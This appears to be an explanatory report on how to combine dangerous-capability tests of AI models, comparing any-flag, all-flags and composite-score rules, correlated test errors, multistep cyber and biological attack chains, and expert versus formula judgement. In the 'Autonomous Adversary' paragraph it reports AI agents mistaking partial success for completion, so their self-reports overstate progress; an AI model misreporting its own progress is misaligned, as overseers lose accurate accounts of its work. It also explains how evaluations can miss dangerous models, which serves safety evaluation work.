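Böttcher and colleagues favour an all-flags sequence for a rare disease if the aims are to use fewer tests and make positive results trustworthy. For dangerous capabilities, the choice depends more on how much harm a miss does. Compared with the ordinary all-flags rule, the any-flag rule here prevents 18 misses and causes 288 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, a miss would have to be more than 176 times as harmful.

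### The same number of false alarms

Each procedure in the table has a different false-alarm rate, so the number of misses alone does not show which is best. A fairer comparison sets every procedure to the same false-alarm rate and then counts the misses. This requires tests with numerical scores, so that evaluators can adjust the thresholds.

Suppose harmless models' scores on each of two tests follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dangerous models' scores have the same spread but a mean of 1.5. Within each group, scores on the two tests are independent. *The efficacy of combining several risk factors as a screening test* (Wald, Morris and Rish, 2005) used similar assumptions to calculate how well several risk factors together could screen for disease. In this example, evaluators accept false alarms for 5 per cent of harmless models.

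A composite score adds the two results. Among harmless models, the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so 5 per cent of them exceed a cutoff of 2.33. Dangerous models have a mean sum of 3, and evaluators miss the roughly 32 per cent that score below the cutoff.

Under the all-flags rule, each test can have a higher false-alarm rate, because a harmless model is classed as dangerous only if both tests flag it. The rate for each test is √0.05, or 22.4 per cent, which puts each threshold at 0.76. A dangerous model exceeds each threshold 77 per cent of the time and both 59 per cent of the time, so the rule misses about 41 per cent of dangerous models.

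The any-flag rule needs much stricter thresholds. Each test must clear √0.95, or 97.5 per cent, of harmless models, which puts the threshold at 1.95. A dangerous model stays below a given threshold 67.5 per cent of the time and below both about 46 per cent of the time.

The ranking of the two sequential rules changes if evaluators limit misses to 5 per cent and count false alarms instead:

| Procedure | Misses, with 5% false alarms | False alarms, with 5% misses |
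|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 32% | 32% |
| All-flags | 41% | 46% |
| Any-flag | 46% | 41% |
| One test alone | 56% | 56% |

The summed score is best in both columns. Of the other two rules, the all-flags rule does better when false alarms must be rare, and the any-flag rule does better when misses must be rare. Developers generally consider a miss the worse error, so the second column is more relevant to them.

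Both sequential rules use equal thresholds here, which suits two equally good tests. When the tests differ, evaluators can lose sensitivity by setting the thresholds badly. Thompson gives a hypothetical any-flag example in which doctors repeat a test for a disease that raises scores more in the second round than in the first. With false alarms fixed at 10 per cent overall, doctors detect 35 per cent of cases using equal thresholds. They detect 39 per cent with the best thresholds, which put almost all the false alarms in the second round, and 30 per cent with thresholds that put most of them in the first.

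### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a general result in statistics published in 1933, explains why the summed score does best. It concerns the likelihood ratio, which compares how often dangerous and harmless models produce a given set of results. If a pair of scores has a ratio of 20, a dangerous model is 20 times as likely as a harmless one to produce it.

When evaluators flag a pair of scores, they catch the dangerous models with that pair but also raise false alarms on the harmless models with it. The likelihood ratio is the share of dangerous models with the pair divided by the share of harmless models with it. Evaluators catch the largest share of dangerous models by flagging the pairs with the highest ratios first and working down until the false-alarm rate reaches 5 per cent. If a rule leaves out a pair with a high ratio and includes one with a lower ratio, evaluators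 could swap the two and catch more dangerous models at the same false-alarm rate.

In the example, the likelihood ratio L for scores x₁ and x₂ follows from the two bell curves:

log L = 1.5 × (x₁ + x₂) − 2.25

The likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of the scores and rises with it. A threshold on the sum is therefore also a threshold on the ratio, so no other rule based on these two scores can catch more dangerous models at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The table shows four cases where the rules disagree.

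| Scores | Likelihood ratio | Summed score | All-flags | Any-flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 0.5 | 20 | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 27 | Dangerous | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.2 | Not dangerous | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| 2.0 and −1.5 | 0.2 | Not dangerous | Not dangerous | Dangerous |

The all-flags rule clears the first model because one score is below its threshold, although the other is very high. It flags the third model, whose scores are almost as common among harmless models as among dangerous ones. The any-flag rule clears the second model, although both scores are just below their thresholds, and flags the fourth because of one score, although the other is very low. Both rules reduce each score to a flag or no flag, so they ignore how far it was from the threshold.

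McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, applied the lemma to cancer screening, where no single biological marker was accurate enough. They showed that, at any false-alarm rate, no combination of markers detects more cases than the risk score, which is the probability that a person has the disease given all the results. The risk score always rises with the likelihood ratio, so both rank people in the same order. Doctors can use this result without deciding how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, although they still need to choose a threshold.

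### What a composite score needs

The lemma assumes that evaluators know how scores are distributed among dangerous models and among harmless ones. In medicine, researchers can estimate these distributions from patients whose diagnosis they later confirm. McIntosh and Pepe recommend regression methods, which find suitable weights for the markers if the sample is large. In *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, Meisner, Carone and colleagues instead look for the weights that detect the most cases at a fixed false-alarm rate.

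Evaluators of AI models have no comparable sample, because few models, if any, have an independently confirmed dangerous capability. They therefore have to choose the weights largely by judgement, and poor weights can remove the advantage of a composite score. Suppose the second test in the example is much weaker, so that dangerous models score only 0.5 higher on it than harmless ones. The first test should then have three times the weight of the second, and the composite misses 53 per cent of dangerous models at 5 per cent false alarms. With equal weights, it misses 59 per cent, more than the 56 per cent the first test misses alone.

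The best composite may also not be a weighted sum, for instance if some dangers show up on only one test. The lemma also can't be used to predict how well a panel of reviewers will do, since they may give each result too much or too little weight. The 32 per cent figure is therefore the best a joint assessment could achieve under these assumptions, and a real one could do much worse.

A full composite score also requires evaluators to run every test on every model. Thompson makes this point about the best weighted sums of medical tests, which doctors cannot calculate until they have all the results. Evaluators would therefore lose the saving from testing in stages.

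Evaluators can keep most of the saving by adding the scores only for models that reach the second stage. In the original two-score example, they could clear every model that scores below 0 on the first test and apply the threshold of 2.33 to the sum for the rest. Half of the harmless models would then skip the second test. This procedure misses about 32.5 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 31.7 per cent for the full composite, and its false-alarm rate is slightly below 5 per cent. The first cut-off clears 6.7 per cent of dangerous models, but the full composite would have missed most of those too.

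This staged procedure misses far fewer dangerous models than the ordinary all-flags sequence because a high score on the first test can make up for a lower one on the second. Much of the loss in an all-flags sequence therefore comes from ignoring earlier scores once a model has passed to the next stage. OpenAI's 2025 framework also keeps earlier results in use, since the Safety Advisory Group considers automated test results alongside any later evidence.

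### When tests make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume independent errors, but two tests of one capability may well fail on the same models. For instance, a model may score too low on both if evaluators do not bring out its full ability. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that such positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive among cases that the first test caught and less sensitive among those it missed.

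To allow for this, statisticians add a covariance term to the formulas. For two tests with a sensitivity of 0.90, the chance that both flag a dangerous model is 0.81 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their results among dangerous models. The chance that both wrongly flag a harmless model is 0.04 + 0.16r, using the correlation among harmless models. If r is the same in both groups, the error rates are:

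| Correlation | All-flags: misses | All-flags: false alarms | Any-flag: misses | Any-flag: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 4% | 1% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 12% | 5.5% | 28% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Correlated errors reduce the number of extra misses under the all-flags rule, because the second test rarely clears a dangerous model that the first one flagged. They increase misses under the any-flag rule, because the second test rarely catches what the first one missed. At a correlation of 0.5, the any-flag rule misses more than five times as many dangerous models as the independent formula predicts, and at a correlation of 1 the second test only repeats the first.

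*Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the same effects in veterinary medicine. It calls the any-flag rule "parallel interpretation" and the all-flags rule "serial interpretation". These terms describe how vets combine the results, whereas Böttcher and colleagues use "parallel" and "series" to describe when doctors run the tests.

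Evaluators who do not know the correlation between two tests can still calculate limits on the share of dangerous models missed. Böttcher and colleagues give inequalities that hold for any form of dependence. If each test has a sensitivity of 0.90, the all-flags rule misses between 10 and 20 per cent of dangerous models, and the any-flag rule misses between 0 and 10 per cent. The any-flag rule therefore never misses more dangerous models than the all-flags rule, but the second test may catch none that the first missed.

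Medical data suggest that the dependence can be large. Böttcher and colleagues examined published results for nine COVID-19 antibody tests. On average, two tests both detected an infection 1.42 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. For two tests with a sensitivity of 0.60, this would raise the sensitivity of the all-flags rule from 0.36 to about 0.51. Among uninfected people the results were close to independent, but the tests gave so few false alarms that the results could not have departed far from independence.

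Fanshawe and colleagues studied 1,309 patients with symptoms who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, and found that the second test did not improve sensitivity. The first test was positive for nine of the ten patients who had cancer. If the errors had been independent, counting a positive on either test should have raised the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99. But the second test also missed the tenth patient, and it added 48 false alarms among the 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cases are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely, but the result shows why evaluators should not assume that a repeated or very similar test gives new evidence.

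Correlation also reduces the advantage of a joint assessment. Suppose the two scores in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, and evaluators reset the thresholds to keep false alarms at 5 per cent.

| Procedure | Misses, independent scores | Misses, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 32% | 47% |
| All-flags | 41% | 50% |
| Any-flag | 46% | 51% |
| One test alone | 56% | 56% |

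All three ways of combining the tests now miss more dangerous models. The all-flags rule misses more because correlated false alarms force evaluators to set stricter thresholds. The summed score's lead over the all-flags rule falls from nine percentage points to about three. When tests are strongly correlated, evaluators may gain more by replacing one than by changing how they combine the results.

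### Pollanen's release gate

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how correlation affects a large set of tests. In the paper, a developer trains many candidate models and releases only those that pass every test. Pollanen calls this a "pass-all" gate. It is the same as the any-flag rule, because failing a single test blocks a model. Several of the paper's other terms also differ from those used here.

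| Pollanen's term | Equivalent here |
|---|---|
| Acceptable or unacceptable model | Harmless or dangerous model, if the requirement concerns a dangerous capability |
| False clearance | Miss |
| Sensitivity, the share of acceptable models that the gate keeps | Specificity of the whole procedure |
| Precision | Share of cleared models that are harmless |

The model has two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, and gives each candidate a hidden score on every test:

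hidden score = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Here θ is a factor that affects all of a candidate's scores, ε is chance variation that differs from test to test, and ρ is the correlation between the scores. A candidate passes a test if its hidden score exceeds a cut-off, which is set separately for each of the two classes to give that class its chosen error rate. For an unacceptable candidate, θ represents how hard its flaw is to detect across the whole set of tests. If ρ is high, a candidate with a large θ will pass most of the tests, however many there are.

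In the main example, each test has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. There are 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, and the target is for 99 per cent of the models that the gate clears to be acceptable. If errors are independent, eight tests are enough to meet this target. An unacceptable candidate passes all eight with a probability of (1 − 0.70)⁸, or about 0.00007, while an acceptable one passes with a probability of 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. From 1,000 unacceptable and 10 acceptable candidates, the gate would clear an average of 0.07 unacceptable and 6.6 acceptable ones.

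The number of tests rises steeply with the correlation:

| Correlation ρ | Tests needed for 99% precision | Acceptable models that the gate keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Adding tests can therefore make up for correlated misses, but only by rejecting more and more harmless models. Pollanen proves that, under these assumptions, requiring a model to pass every test can achieve any precision below 100 per cent if there are enough tests, but the share of acceptable models that pass falls towards zero as tests are added.

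A gate that allows a few failures can avoid this problem if errors are independent. Such a gate is in effect a composite score that counts flags. With 20 independent tests, a gate that requires 15 passes meets the 99 per cent target and keeps almost every acceptable model, whereas a pass-all gate keeps 36 per cent. At a correlation of 0.3, no gate with 20 tests meets the target, and with 80 tests only the pass-all gate does, keeping 28 per cent of acceptable models. The advantage of a joint assessment again shrinks as the correlation rises.

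Pollanen calculated these figures from assumed error rates and did not measure any actual set of tests. The figures also depend heavily on the assumption that unacceptable candidates are 100 times as common as acceptable ones. If the two were equally common, the same formula would require four independent tests instead of eight. A developer deciding about a single model would have to replace this ratio with its own pre-test estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous.

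In the model, every test also has the same error rates, and all correlation comes from one shared source. Other forms of dependence can make a joint assessment more useful. Pollanen describes two classes that pass each test equally often. In one class, a candidate always passes both tests or fails both, while in the other it always passes exactly one. Neither test alone can distinguish the classes, but the two results together identify them perfectly. All-flags and any-flag rules would still make errors, because each treats some candidates from both classes the same way.

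Evaluators rarely know the correlation in advance, and if they underestimate it, a pass-all gate can release many more unacceptable models than they expect. In another of Pollanen's hypothetical cases, a team applies 12 tests to 500 versions of a model, of which 10 are acceptable. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2, so it expects the gate to release 0.4 unacceptable versions on average. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the gate releases 4.3, and the share of released versions that are acceptable falls from 94 to 62 per cent. Raising that share to 99 per cent would take 216 tests instead of 22.

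## When does a single composite assessment hide a dangerous capability?

A composite score hides a dangerous capability when only one test reveals it and low scores on the other tests pull the total below the threshold. Specialists in composite indices call this effect compensation. It leads evaluators to clear a dangerous model if that one capability is enough to cause harm. But if an attacker needs every ability that the tests measure, a model with one high score and several low ones may be safe, and the low scores ought to count.

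### One high score among low ones

In the earlier two-score example, dangerous models scored 1.5 standard deviations above harmless ones on both tests. Suppose instead that the danger lies in a single ability, which raises the score on one test by 3 standard deviations and does not affect the other. The thresholds do not change, because they depend only on the scores of harmless models, and 5 per cent of harmless models still cause false alarms.

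| Rule | Caught, if the danger raises both scores by 1.5 | Caught, if it raises one score by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 68% | 68% |
| All-flags | 59% | 22% |
| Any-flag | 54% | 86% |

The summed score catches the same share of dangerous models in both cases because the total rises by 3 either way. The any-flag rule now does best, since a score that averages 3 usually exceeds the rule's threshold of 1.95. Under the all-flags rule, the first test flags nearly every dangerous model, but the second flags only 22 per cent of them, the same share as among harmless models.

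The Neyman-Pearson lemma still holds. For these models the likelihood ratio depends only on the first score, so the best composite gives the second test no weight. That composite catches 91 per cent of them. The equally weighted sum is the best rule only for a dangerous capability that raises both scores equally.

Compensation gets worse as evaluators add tests that do not measure the dangerous ability. Each of these tests adds chance variation to the sum without helping to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. The next table assumes a fixed false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a dangerous ability that still raises one score by 3.

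| Number of tests | Summed score catches | Any-flag catches | All-flags catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 38% | 76% | 9% |
| 10 | 24% | 68% | 7% |

The any-flag rule also becomes less sensitive as tests are added, because more tests require stricter thresholds, but it loses much less sensitivity than averaging does. A developer that broadens its set of tests and averages the results may therefore get worse at detecting a single dangerous ability.

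A weighted average can hide a dangerous capability whatever the weights, as long as more than one test counts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, proves that under any such average, a system can do worse than another on the one dimension that matters and still get the better total. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 on one of five equally weighted danger tests and 10 on the rest, for a mean of 26, while another scores 30 on all five. A threshold of 28 flags the second model and clears the first. The paper accepts composites for ranking systems that already meet a safety requirement, but not for deciding whether they meet it.

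Uneven results are common in other kinds of AI evaluation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which measures how models affect their users, reports that GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom on its pooled positive measures but had the best positive results on a test of support for creativity. Giving every benchmark equal weight also changed part of the ranking. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) recommends publishing each average with a measure of how evenly the model performs across the areas the benchmark covers.

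### Several routes or several steps

The 86 per cent in the first table is a success rate only if one ability is enough to cause harm. If an attacker needs both abilities, a model with just one of them is harmless, and the any-flag rule raises a false alarm on 86 per cent of such models. The all-flags rule does so on only 22 per cent. To choose a rule, evaluators therefore need a threat model, which is an account of how an attacker would use the AI model to cause harm, as well as the error rates.

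A threat is disjunctive if any one of several abilities is enough to carry it out, and conjunctive if an attacker needs all of them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity is disjunctive because a model can reach it either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. If evaluators tested each ability and averaged the two scores, they could rate a model below the threshold even though one of its abilities meets it.

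*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses three rules to combine an attacker's methods. Under "AND", all the methods have to succeed. Under "OR", the attacker can try every method and needs only one to succeed. Under "CHOICE", the attacker can try only one method, and it has to succeed.

Suppose three alternative methods succeed 5, 5 and 60 per cent of the time. The mean is 23 per cent, which is the right figure only for an attacker who picks one method at random. An attacker who can try only one method, and knows which is best, succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who can try all three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40, or 64 per cent.

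| How the tests relate to the harm | Suitable rule | Effect of a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| They measure the same ability several times | Sum or average | Reduces chance error |
| They measure alternative routes | Any-flag rule, or the highest score | Hides an isolated high score |
| They measure steps that are all necessary | All-flags rule, or the product of success rates | Lets easy steps outweigh a missing one |
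| They measure necessary steps, some with alternative routes | Any-flag rule within a step, all-flags rule between steps | Can cause both errors |

Many real threats belong in the last row. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological attack as a series of necessary stages, but argues that an attacker could acquire materials or deliver a weapon in more than one way. Treating acquisition or delivery as a single obstacle therefore understates the attacker's chance of success.

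Replacing the ordinary mean with another kind of average can help or do harm, depending on the threat. In a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, a very low score sharply lowers the result, as *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) explains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recommends averages that penalise weak areas, because the ordinary mean overstates the general ability of an uneven model. Such averages suit a conjunctive threat, but for a disjunctive one they hide a single high score even more than the ordinary mean does. The model that scored 90 on one test and 10 on four others has a geometric mean of 16 and an ordinary mean of 26.

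### A chain of five steps

Suppose an attack requires five steps. Without AI, 60 per cent of novices who reach any of the first four steps complete it, but only 5 per cent of those who reach the last step do. A generalist model raises the success rate on each of the first four steps to 90 per cent but does not help with the last. A specialist model raises only the success rate on the last step, to 60 per cent.

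| | Mean of the five rates | Weakest step | Product of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 49% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Generalist model | 73% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Specialist model | 60% | 60% | 7.8% |

Evaluators flag only the generalist if they set a threshold of 70 per cent for the mean, and only the specialist if they set one of 50 per cent for the weakest step. They flag both if they set a threshold of 3 per cent for the product.

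The product is the novice's chance of completing the attack, so it is the closest measure of the risk. The mean ranks the two models in the wrong order. The product can't be higher than the score on the weakest step, so a low score there can be good evidence that an attack will fail. But that score doesn't reflect changes in the other steps. The generalist makes success five times as likely while leaving the weakest step at 5 per cent.

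If a model raises the success rate of one step, the chance of completing the whole attack rises by the same factor. Raising an easy step from 60 to 90 per cent multiplies the overall chance by 1.5, while raising the last step from 5 to 35 per cent, also a gain of 30 percentage points, multiplies it by 7. If a model made the first four steps certain but didn't help with the last, the overall chance would be only 5 per cent.

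Murray and colleagues apply this arithmetic to nine types of cyberattack. They measure AI's contribution to each step as the logarithm of the factor by which it raises the step's success rate, so the contributions can be summed. They did not ask experts for new estimates where the success rate without AI was already 85 per cent or more, because there was little room for improvement. They estimate from their models that AI helps most with gaining entry, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but the pattern varied widely between attacks. Most of the estimates came from a language model simulating an expert, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

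An evaluator who watches only the hardest step can miss the combined effect of smaller gains. The generalist's four improvements of 1.5 times each multiply to about 5 times. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument about biological risk from ESM3, a model used in protein research. In its assessment, ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier, and it cites earlier mathematical work showing that this in effect shortens the chain. The assessment of those four steps is subjective and does not measure how much easier each one becomes.

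A low score on one step is evidence of safety only if the user cannot complete that step by other means. Suppose a more skilled accomplice, or a second AI model, raises the success rate on the last step to 60 per cent for everyone. A novice then succeeds 8 per cent of the time without the generalist model and 39 per cent with it. The model still makes success five times as likely, but it now adds about 32 percentage points to the novice's chance instead of fewer than 3. The step must also remain difficult. Anterola and colleagues regard the physical and practical barriers to biological attacks as real but eroding, partly because of laboratory automation, so an argument from the weakest step needs regular review.

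Multiplying the pass rates for each step gives the correct overall rate only if each rate is measured among people who have completed the previous steps. Separate tests of each step do not provide such rates. If 60 per cent of users pass each of five separate tests, multiplying gives 7.8 per cent. But if the same 60 per cent pass all five, perhaps because they are more skilled, the true figure is 60 per cent.

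### Tests built around bottlenecks

Google DeepMind has designed cyberattack tests around the stages of an attack that take the most time, effort or knowledge. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, and chose seven common types of attack. They used breach records and expert estimates to identify the most demanding stages, then selected 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills needed at those stages.

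Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, or 22 per cent. Its success rate was 40 per cent on avoiding detection and attribution, 30 per cent on developing malicious software, 11 per cent on gathering information and 6 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities. The overall rate is a poor measure of any one of these skills. But each skill had so few challenges that one more success could change its rate by several percentage points.

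The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities, the model's weakest area, and often overlooked evasion, its strongest. A composite of those evaluations would have given little weight to the skill that most needed attention. The framework also produces a composite score, for how far a model could reduce the cost of attacks, but its designers first choose the tests based on a threat model.

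A test of a complete attack avoids the problem of combining steps. Anterola and colleagues compile results from a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps:

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged the same number of steps, but Mythos Preview finished the attack three times as often. The evidence for a real difference is weak. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in six, and Mythos Preview completed the attack in only three of ten attempts in an earlier evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. Still, the results show that evaluators cannot use a model's average number of steps to determine how often it finishes the attack.

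Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model whose rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of runs fixed in advance. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for this rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to meet that requirement. For one success in ten runs, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent. Requiring at least two or three successes would work better.

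They also multiplied expert estimates for the separate phases of an attack and got a success rate of 8.4 per cent, far below the 60 per cent that Mythos Preview achieved in the simulation. The figures are not directly comparable, because the estimates were for ransomware attacks on small businesses, which have different bottlenecks, and the simulation does not measure success against real targets. Even so, evaluators should check a product of estimates against complete trials wherever they can.

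The bottleneck may also change from one model to the next. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) evaluates AI agents stage by stage in simulated attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often reached the later stages but failed to confirm its access or to keep its tools running reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to finishing and failed mostly at handling extracted data and recovering from errors. Weights that suit one model's weaknesses may therefore be wrong for its successor. The agents also sometimes mistook partial success for completion and moved on too early, so a score based on their own reports of each stage would be too high.

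Biology has no equivalent of the 32-step simulation. Anterola and colleagues found no biological evaluation that covers the whole chain, leaves room for higher scores and is widely accepted outside the company that runs it. Most existing tests measure knowledge of the early stages. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, leading models score about 52 per cent and experts about 22 per cent, but the measured help that models give with a complete attack remains low and uncertain. An average of these results would depend mostly on how many knowledge tests the evaluators included.

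Anterola and colleagues would count a model's help only at the bottleneck stages, and would trigger safeguards if that help multiplied the chance of a successful attack by some factor, such as two. They cannot yet apply this rule because nobody has published the necessary estimates for each stage.

### Weights from a threat model

A defender of composites can reply that evaluators don't have to weight every test equally or even add the scores. The product in the five-step example is itself a composite score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to get the numbers for such a product. Experts estimate how each level of capability would affect each part of an attack, give a range for their uncertainty, and revise their estimates after discussion.

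This works if the threat model is right. In the two-score example, evaluators who put all the weight on the first test catch 91 per cent of the models whose danger shows there, but only 5 per cent of those whose danger shows on the second. If the two kinds of model are equally common, this weighting catches 48 per cent of them, while the any-flag rule catches 86 per cent of each kind. When evaluators don't know which ability will appear first, they need a formula in which the highest score dominates.

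Evaluators can also keep the sum and add an override. For example, they could flag a model if the sum of its scores exceeds 2.51 or either score exceeds 2.24, which would keep false alarms at 5 per cent.

| Rule | Caught, if the danger raises both scores by 1.5 | Caught, if it raises one score by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 68% | 68% |
| Any-flag | 54% | 86% |
| Sum with override | 66% | 83% |

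The override does 2 percentage points worse when the danger shows on both tests and 15 points better when it shows on only one. It keeps a low score on one test from offsetting a high score on the other, with little loss, provided that a high score on one test alone can mean danger. For a threat that requires both capabilities, it would add false alarms.

Evaluators can also introduce weights by accident. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a composite of three refusal benchmarks in which one ran in the opposite direction from the others, so averaging them cancelled part of what they had in common. Reversing that benchmark's scale made the composite easier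 to estimate from a small sample of questions.

Even with a common scale and deliberate weights, evaluators have to decide which trade-offs to allow. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives an example from legal work, where a high score for numerical reasoning does not make up for a citation that nobody can trace. Likewise, a model's poor knowledge of chemistry does not make up for its ability to break into computer networks.

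Holistic reviewers can keep low scores from offsetting a very high one without a formula, provided they see each result separately. They can then ask whether the ability behind the high score would be enough to cause harm, or would remove the main obstacle to an attack. For instance, OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages from the initial idea to release, so reviewers can see where a model is strong. They couldn't see this from an average alone. CSIS recommends that evaluators state which bottleneck a model removes or weakens, how this changes the speed, scale or expertise of an attack, and which human tasks and physical constraints remain.

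## Can the same evidence lead reviewers to opposite verdicts?

Reviewers who see every result separately still have to decide how much each one counts, so they can agree on all the facts and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 on a quiz, red-teamers rate it at 40, and reviewers consider an overall score above 60 dangerous. A reviewer who gives the quiz two-thirds of the weight gets 67, while one who gives it one-third gets 53. A panel's verdict can also depend on whether its members vote on the parts of the question or on the whole.

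### Expert judgement and fixed formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with fixed formulas since the 1940s. In a typical study, experts and a formula use the same information, such as people's test scores and interview ratings, to predict something researchers can check later. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies. In most of the others, neither method had a large lead.

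*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) made the same comparison for hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
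|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Before any statistical correction, the formula did better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students, for whom faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with the outcome and the formula 0.54. Some formulas had an advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same data the formulas were then used to predict. Under the strictest correction for this, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse.

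The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues attribute the experts' poorer results to choosing weights badly and applying them inconsistently. An expert may count past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next, and these departures from their usual practice tend to be mistakes. Earlier research had shown that a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements generally predicts better than the expert. Such a formula keeps the expert's average weights but applies them the same way every time.

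Experts were still useful for gathering the information, but they were weak at combining it. A panel also has to combine information when it turns test scores and red-team reports into a verdict on a model.

### How far this applies to dangerous capabilities

The researchers in these studies could compare each prediction with what happened later, but evaluators of AI models have almost no such outcomes to help them set weights or measure how often reviewers are right. When an employer has too few cases to fit a formula, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from earlier research or from experts, preferably several. They also note that a weighted sum usually predicts well even with imperfect weights, unless a factor that used to count in someone's favour starts to count against them.

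That reply is weaker for AI evaluations. A weighted sum tolerates imperfect weights only if adding the scores is roughly the right method, which it isn't for an attack with several necessary steps. A correlation also measures accuracy over many ordinary cases, whereas a developer worries mostly about one rare and very harmful miss. A formula that predicts well on average could still be poor at detecting an unusual kind of dangerous model.

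Employers have argued that formulas go out of date as jobs change. Kuncel and colleagues answer that they know of no evidence for this, and that models of what managers do have changed little since the 1950s. AI developers have much better grounds for the same objection, and it was one of Anthropic's reasons for no longer specifying its tests in advance.

Reviewers may also know something decisive that the formula leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the comparison between experts and formulas famous, gave the example of a man with a broken leg. A formula based on the man's habits may predict that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent is a faulty test, and reviewers need some way to discard its score. But people tend to see such exceptions too often, which is one reason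 experts do worse than formulas that ignore them.

The evidence on inconsistency probably transfers best to dangerous-capability evaluation, because it doesn't depend on what is being judged. It gives developers a reason to have reviewers weigh evidence the same way for every model, even if nobody can prove which weights are right.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a compromise between a formula and free judgement. Decision-makers list a few important questions in advance, score each one separately, and discuss the overall verdict only when they can see all the scores.

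The method comes from research on job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli army, found that interviewers' overall impressions poorly predicted recruits' later success. He had the interviewers rate six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the old impressions had. Interviewers' intuitive judgements were also useful if made after rating the traits, and combining them with the average gave the best predictions.

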